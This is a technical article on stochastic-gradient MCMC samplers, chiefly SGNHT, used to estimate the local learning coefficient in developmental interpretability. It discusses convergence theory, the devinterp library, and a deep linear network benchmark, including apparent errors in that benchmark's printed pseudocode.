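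The table gives some of their results with A = 1. The score is the loss on test data, averaged over the samples, and lower is better. The MNIST task is to tell sevens from nines by logistic regression on 100 features. For the classification datasets "letter" and "acoustic", they trained a small nonlinear model, with 4,326 parameters for letter and 1,083 for acoustic.

| Dataset | h | SGHMC | SGNHT | CCAdL | mCCAdL |
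|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 0.00012 | 0.419 | 0.263 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 0.0005 | 3.355 | 0.241 | failed | 0.156 |
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 0.0012 | infinite | 0.295 | failed | 0.162 |
| Letter | 0.02 | 1.524 | 0.427 | failed | 0.432 |
| Letter | 0.025 | 2.434 | 0.391 | failed | 0.469 |
| Acoustic | 0.0015 | 0.873 | 0.657 | failed | 0.579 |

On MNIST, mCCAdL's largest step size was more than ten times the largest in the original CCAdL experiments. SGNHT also stayed stable throughout, but its losses were clearly higher than mCCAdL's, except on the "letter" dataset, where SGNHT did slightly better at A = 1 and mCCAdL did better at A = 10.

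This score is more relevant to the LLC than test error is, because it averages the loss over the samples, as the LLC estimator does (on training data). The MNIST model has 100 parameters, so its LLC should be about 50. At the middle step size, SGNHT's average loss exceeds mCCAdL's by 0.085, which comes to about 1,040 when multiplied by the 12,214 training examples. Two chains that both sampled the posterior well could not differ by nearly that much. mCCAdL may not be accurate enough either, since its own scores differ between step sizes by up to 0.014, or about 170 on the same scale. A sampler can therefore classify better than its rivals and still be too inaccurate for measuring λ.

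### What the convergence proofs cover

All of these repairs take for granted that the chain settles down somewhere. For degenerate losses that is itself in doubt, whatever the noise.

For a deep linear network with M layers, the loss squares a product of M weight matrices, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that it is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights. Its gradient therefore has degree 2M − 1, which is linear for one layer but cubic for two. Most of the global convergence proofs for SGLD that they survey do not cover networks with two or more layers, because they assume conditions under which the gradient grows no faster than linearly. Many assume a Lipschitz condition, under which the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Others assume an auxiliary function that has bounded second derivatives and stays above a fixed multiple of the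 squared gradient.

The trouble comes from overshooting. For a single parameter with loss w⁴, the gradient part of an SGLD step moves w by 2εnβw³. Once w² exceeds 1/(εnβ), that step carries the chain past zero to a point further out than where it began, and the next step is larger still. With the settings used earlier for small networks (ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and nβ about 8,700), this happens beyond |w| ≈ 15, while the posterior has a typical width of about 0.07. Gaussian noise will eventually throw the chain that far if it runs forever, which is why the theorems fail, but this would not happen in a real run. In a network the margin can be much smaller, since large weights in one layer steepen the loss in another.

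For SGNHT there are fewer proofs, and they cover different ground. The exponential-convergence theorem of Leimkuhler and colleagues covers the thermostat itself, but only in continuous time and with noise that is constant and equal in all directions. There are no finite steps to overshoot, so they can allow a loss such as w⁴. They do require the second derivatives of U to stay below a fixed multiple of 1 + |∇U|, and a short calculation shows that even the smallest deep linear network breaks this rule. Take two layers of one weight each, a target c other than zero, and a localising spring:

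U(a, b) = (ab − c)² + (γ/2)(a² + b²)

Along the curve b = c/a, the first term and its gradient are zero. As a grows, the spring term contributes a gradient of about γa, while the largest second derivative grows like 2a², so no fixed multiple of the gradient can bound it. The theorem therefore does not apply, but this does not show that the chain fails to converge.

*Exponential relaxation of the Nosé-Hoover equation under Brownian heating* (2018) gives an earlier proof of exponential convergence by a different method, also for the continuous equation. Leimkuhler, Matthews and Vlaar (2019) conjecture in *Partitioned Integrators for Thermodynamic Parameterization of Neural Networks* that such results extend to noise that varies with position, but they do not prove it.

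The one general theory of the discrete algorithm with minibatches comes from Chen, Ding and Carin (2016). *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators* bounds the error of a family of samplers that includes SGNHT. After L steps of size h, the bias is of order 1/(Lh) + h^K, where K, the order of the integrator, is 1 for the simplest scheme and 2 for a symmetric splitting. But the paper assumes that a stationary distribution exists, which the 2014 reviewer questioned, and leaves the other conditions to be checked for each model. It also assumes the usual Lipschitz condition on the dynamics. SGNHT violates a global version of this condition even on a quadratic loss, because its friction term ξp is a product of two of its variables.

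Their conclusion that minibatch noise does not affect the long-run error beyond h^K is also hard to accept as it stands. Without a noise estimate, SGHMC has a temperature error of B/A, which is proportional to h, so a second-order integrator cannot reduce it to order h². Sekkat and Stoltz find the same first-order term.

None of these results covers an SGNHT chain with finite steps and varying minibatch noise on a deep linear network. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that theorists should seek local guarantees instead, since an LLC chain only has to sample well near w₀. Restricting the proofs to a bounded region would not be enough, because the Gaussian pull towards w₀ does not confine the chain to one. A central issue, in their view, is what keeps a chain in the well-behaved region for the length of a run.

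## Use and testing for the learning coefficient, 2023 to 2026

No theorem covers the chains researchers run, so they test LLC samplers on models whose coefficient is known. In 2023, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD's estimates with those of a Metropolis-adjusted sampler, which keeps the accept-or-reject step that SGLD skips, and with the exact coefficients of deep linear networks. SGNHT came into LLC work as a second option in Timaeus's software, and Hitchcock and Hoogland later included it in a much larger test.

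### SGNHT in devinterp

In version 1 of devinterp, SGLD and SGNHT were separate classes, and the example code used SGLD. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) warn users in *DevInterp* that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science" and will take "some time and pain".

In January 2025, version 1.3.0 introduced SGMCMC, which combines the two earlier classes, according to Timaeus' *Releases* page. It also adds options for a prior and for preconditioning (a separate step size for each parameter). The old classes remained, with deprecation warnings. The prior can supply the pull towards w₀, so anyone with older code that calls SGNHT directly may want to check that its update includes this pull.

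Version 2.0 of *DevInterp* followed in 2026. Its PyPI page lists SGLD sampling among the features and does not mention SGNHT or RMSPropSGLD. The page's version 1 example passes a sampler as an argument. The version 2 example passes no sampler, only a step size, a value of nβ and the number of chains and draws, so a newcomer who follows it will be using SGLD.

### A benchmark with known answers

The benchmark that Hitchcock and Hoogland published in July 2025 uses deep linear networks in four size classes:

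| Class | Layers | Layer width |
|---|---|---|
| 100K | 2 to 10 | 50 to 500 |
| 1M | 2 to 20 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 10M | 2 to 20 | 500 to 2,000 |
| 100M | 2 to 40 | 500 to 3,000 |

The class names give the approximate number of parameters. For each test problem, a program picks the number of layers and their widths at random, then fills the weight matrices with random numbers. With probability 1/2 for each layer, it reduces the matrix's rank by setting some rows or columns to zero. The resulting weights are the true parameter w₀, and no training takes place. Inputs are uniform between −10 and 10, and the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1/4.

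Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 problems per class, each with a million data points. They ran one chain of 50,000 steps per problem from w₀, with batches of 500 and γ = 1, and averaged the loss over the last 5,000 steps. With β = 1/log n, the multiplier nβ is about 72,000. The deep linear network experiments took roughly 1,000 GPU hours.

The true values come from a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. The formula uses only the layer widths and the rank of the product of all the matrices. If every layer is 100 wide and the product has full rank, the LLC is 100²/2 = 5,000 for any number of layers. A ten-layer network of this kind has 100,000 parameters, so its LLC would be 50,000 if the minimum were non-degenerate.

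Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD, SGHMC, SGNHT and two adaptive versions of SGLD. RMSPropSGLD divides each parameter's step size by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. AdamSGLD also replaces the current gradient with a running average of the gradients.

RMSPropSGLD takes smaller steps where the gradient noise is strong, without measuring its temperature. Near a minimum, most of the squared gradient is noise, so the step size in direction i is roughly proportional to 1/σᵢ, where σᵢ² is the noise variance. The excess temperature, εᵢVᵢ/4, is then proportional to σᵢ, whereas under plain SGLD it is proportional to σᵢ². If one direction has 100 times the noise variance of another, its excess temperature is 100 times as large under SGLD but only about 10 times as large under RMSPropSGLD. This reduces the uneven heating that a single thermostat cannot correct. Flat directions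 also get longer steps, which helps the chain spread along them.

### The results of July 2025

At each step size, Hitchcock and Hoogland recorded the mean relative error (λ̂ − λ)/λ, its standard deviation across problems, and the share of runs that failed with an undefined number. They also counted how often two estimates had the same order as the true values. The ordering can matter more than the absolute value to someone tracking a network through training.

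Every sampler reached a mean error near zero at some step size. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did so over a wider range of step sizes and with less spread, and they kept the true order more reliably. At the step sizes where SGLD's mean error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. In the 100K class the advantage of the adaptive samplers was less clear, and Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on problem size.

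They recommended RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD partly because its failures are easier to notice, which is useful on a real network, where nobody knows the true LLC. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD's loss traces show large spikes and its estimates exceed d/2, the theoretical maximum, by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss traces.

The results for small networks are harder to interpret because the printed estimator subtracts the loss at w₀ as measured on a single batch of 500. For a network with 100 outputs, the output noise alone gives that baseline a standard error of about 0.16. Multiplied by 72,000, this becomes an error of about 11,000 in the LLC, when the true value might be 5,000. For a network 2,000 wide, the error is about 51,000 against a true value of up to 2 million, or under 3 per cent at full rank. If the code followed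 the printed formula, this noise would have obscured differences between samplers in the smallest class.

The true values may also be wrong for the point where the chain starts. Many settings of the weights can give the same linear map, and some are more degenerate than others. Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient at the most degenerate of them, whereas the chain starts at one particular setting, w₀. For example, a network might have two layers of width 100, with the first matrix zero and the second invertible. Near this point, the loss is low only if all 10,000 entries of the first matrix are small, so the local coefficient is 10,000/2 = 5,000, but the formula gives 3,750. A perfect local sampler's estimate would therefore appear 33 per cent too high, and a sampler that underestimates would look more accurate than it is.

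The benchmark's recipe can produce such cases because it lowers the rank of some layers and leaves others unchanged. In a two-layer network, it lowers the rank of exactly one layer half the time. When this happens and the widths are equal, the formula's value is about 8 per cent too low on average.

### What changed in the revision

The current version of the benchmark paper, which cites work from January 2026, distinguishes "special" parameters, which are more degenerate, from "generic" ones. It covers special parameters in the four original size classes and generic ones in networks of about 10,000 parameters. In the small-network comparison, Hitchcock and Hoogland find that SGHMC and SGNHT perform best for both kinds, while SGLD underestimates the LLC at special parameters.

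A chain that has not had time to spread would probably underestimate the learning coefficient. Degenerate directions have weak gradients and a wide posterior, and momentum helps a chain move along them. SGHMC, which has fixed friction and no thermostat, also did well, so momentum probably explains more of SGNHT's success here than the thermostat does.

The case for using RMSPropSGLD in large networks still holds. The momentum samplers performed better only at around 10,000 parameters, and the revision still concludes that RMSPropSGLD's advantages seem to carry over to other architectures. For small networks, the July 2025 advice now looks too general.

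### The SGNHT that the benchmark prints

The pseudocode for SGNHT in the benchmark paper differs from the 2014 algorithm in three places, and all three differences remain in the revision. The table uses the rescaled form, in which u is the parameter change per step and α is the friction. The step size is η in one version and ε in the other.

| Part of the update | Ding and colleagues | Hitchcock and Hoogland |
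|---|---|---|
| Gradient term | η∇Ũ | (ε/2)∇Ũ |
| Variance of the added noise | 2aη, with a fixed | 2αε, with the current α |
| Change in friction | u·u/d − η | ‖u‖/d − ε |

Normal Computing's implementation matches Ding and colleagues on all three points. The following is an inference from the printed lines, and the benchmark's code may well be different.

The gradient should be multiplied by one half in SGLD, where the injected noise has variance ε. In a momentum sampler, friction α and noise of variance 2αε keep each component of u at variance ε, the correct value for the full gradient. Halving the gradient changes the stationary density from exp(−U) to exp(−U/2), so the chain samples at temperature 2 and the LLC estimate doubles. The SGHMC update, as printed, also includes the factor of one half.

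The benchmark's reported near-zero mean errors do not rule this out. A chain with tiny steps hardly leaves w₀ and gives an estimate near zero, while a chain with larger steps that samples at temperature 2 gives twice the true value, so the mean error must cross zero at some step size in between. Sampling at temperature 2 would also make SGHMC and SGNHT look better at special parameters, where slow exploration lowers estimates, because the two errors would partly cancel.

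The noise term affects the thermostat itself. In the 2014 algorithm, friction can rise until it removes all the energy that the gradient noise adds, because the deliberate noise stays fixed. In the printed version the deliberate noise rises with the friction. The two always balance at the target temperature, and the energy from the gradient noise is left over. If we read the last row with the missing square restored, the friction after t steps is roughly

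α² = α₀² + ε²Vt/4

where α₀ is the initial friction. The friction never settles. The excess kinetic temperature is about εV/(8α), so it falls slowly as α grows, but it does not reach zero in any finite run.

The unsquared norm looks like a misprint. Taken literally, it would set the target for the kinetic temperature at dε, which equals 1 only if the step size is 1/d. For a network with a million parameters and a step size of 10⁻⁷, the target would be 0.1.

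### Short chains and a slow thermostat

Even the 2014 algorithm would have trouble with the length of a typical LLC chain. The friction approaches its final value α* = a + ηV/2 over about α*/η steps, or

a/η + V/2

The second part does not depend on the step size. In the benchmark, V is about 10 million times σ², the variance of the per-example loss gradient for one parameter. If σ² averages 1, the friction needs at least 5 million steps to settle, but the chains ran for 50,000. A single-layer network on the benchmark's data would have σ² = 33, though in the deeper networks the low-rank layers remove the noise from many directions. The friction probably did not have time to settle unless it started close to α*.

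The first part, a/η, depends on how the user converts an SGLD step size into one for SGNHT. SGNHT drifts downhill at the same average speed as SGLD with step size ε when η = εa/2, which makes a/η equal to 2/ε. If a user instead sets η = ε, with a friction of 0.01, SGNHT would drift 200 times as fast as SGLD, and the thermostat would also respond much sooner. The table compares the two choices, leaving out gradient noise.

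| SGLD step size | Steps in the chain | Settling time at the same speed | Settling time with η = ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 40,000 | about 200 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 2,000 | about 100 |

The first row uses a step size from Lau and colleagues' smallest networks, and the last uses the example settings for devinterp 2.0, assuming one step per draw and no burn-in. At the same speed as SGLD, the thermostat is too slow in every row. With η = ε, it has time to work in the second and third rows, although in the third the friction overshoots and oscillates for much of the run. *SGMCMC samplers*, a page in the documentation of another sampling library, SGMCMCJax, also lists sensitivity to the step size and the time taken to adapt the friction as drawbacks of SGNHT.

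The example settings for devinterp 2.0 also use nβ = 30, far below the benchmark's 72,000. Since V grows with the square of nβ, there is much less gradient noise to correct. With batches of 32 and σ² = 1, V is about 28, and SGLD at a step size of 0.001 would sample at a temperature less than 1 per cent too high, so a thermostat would help little. But with nβ this low, an LLC estimate of 30 means that the loss along the chain averages one unit above its value at w₀, which can be far from the small-tolerance limit that defines the LLC.

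### Language models and diagnostics

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried two of their samplers, SGLD and RMSPropSGLD, on a small language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. They estimated the LLC of individual attention heads at checkpoints during training, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. For the head whose results they show, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes than SGLD and fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed outright, whereas SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. They did not run SGNHT on this model, so they tested it only on linear networks.

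Devinterp's first version came with notebooks for calibration and diagnostics, and Timaeus added a tool for sweeping over step sizes and inverse temperatures in version 1.0.0. A sweep shows whether the estimate stays roughly constant over a range of step sizes. A stable estimate is better evidence than one plausible value, although a chain at the wrong temperature can also give stable estimates.

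SGNHT allows two further checks that need no extra gradients. One is to plot the friction against the step number. If the friction is still drifting when averaging begins, the thermostat has not settled. The other is to compute the kinetic temperature separately for each layer, since the overall average can hide layers that are too hot or too cold.
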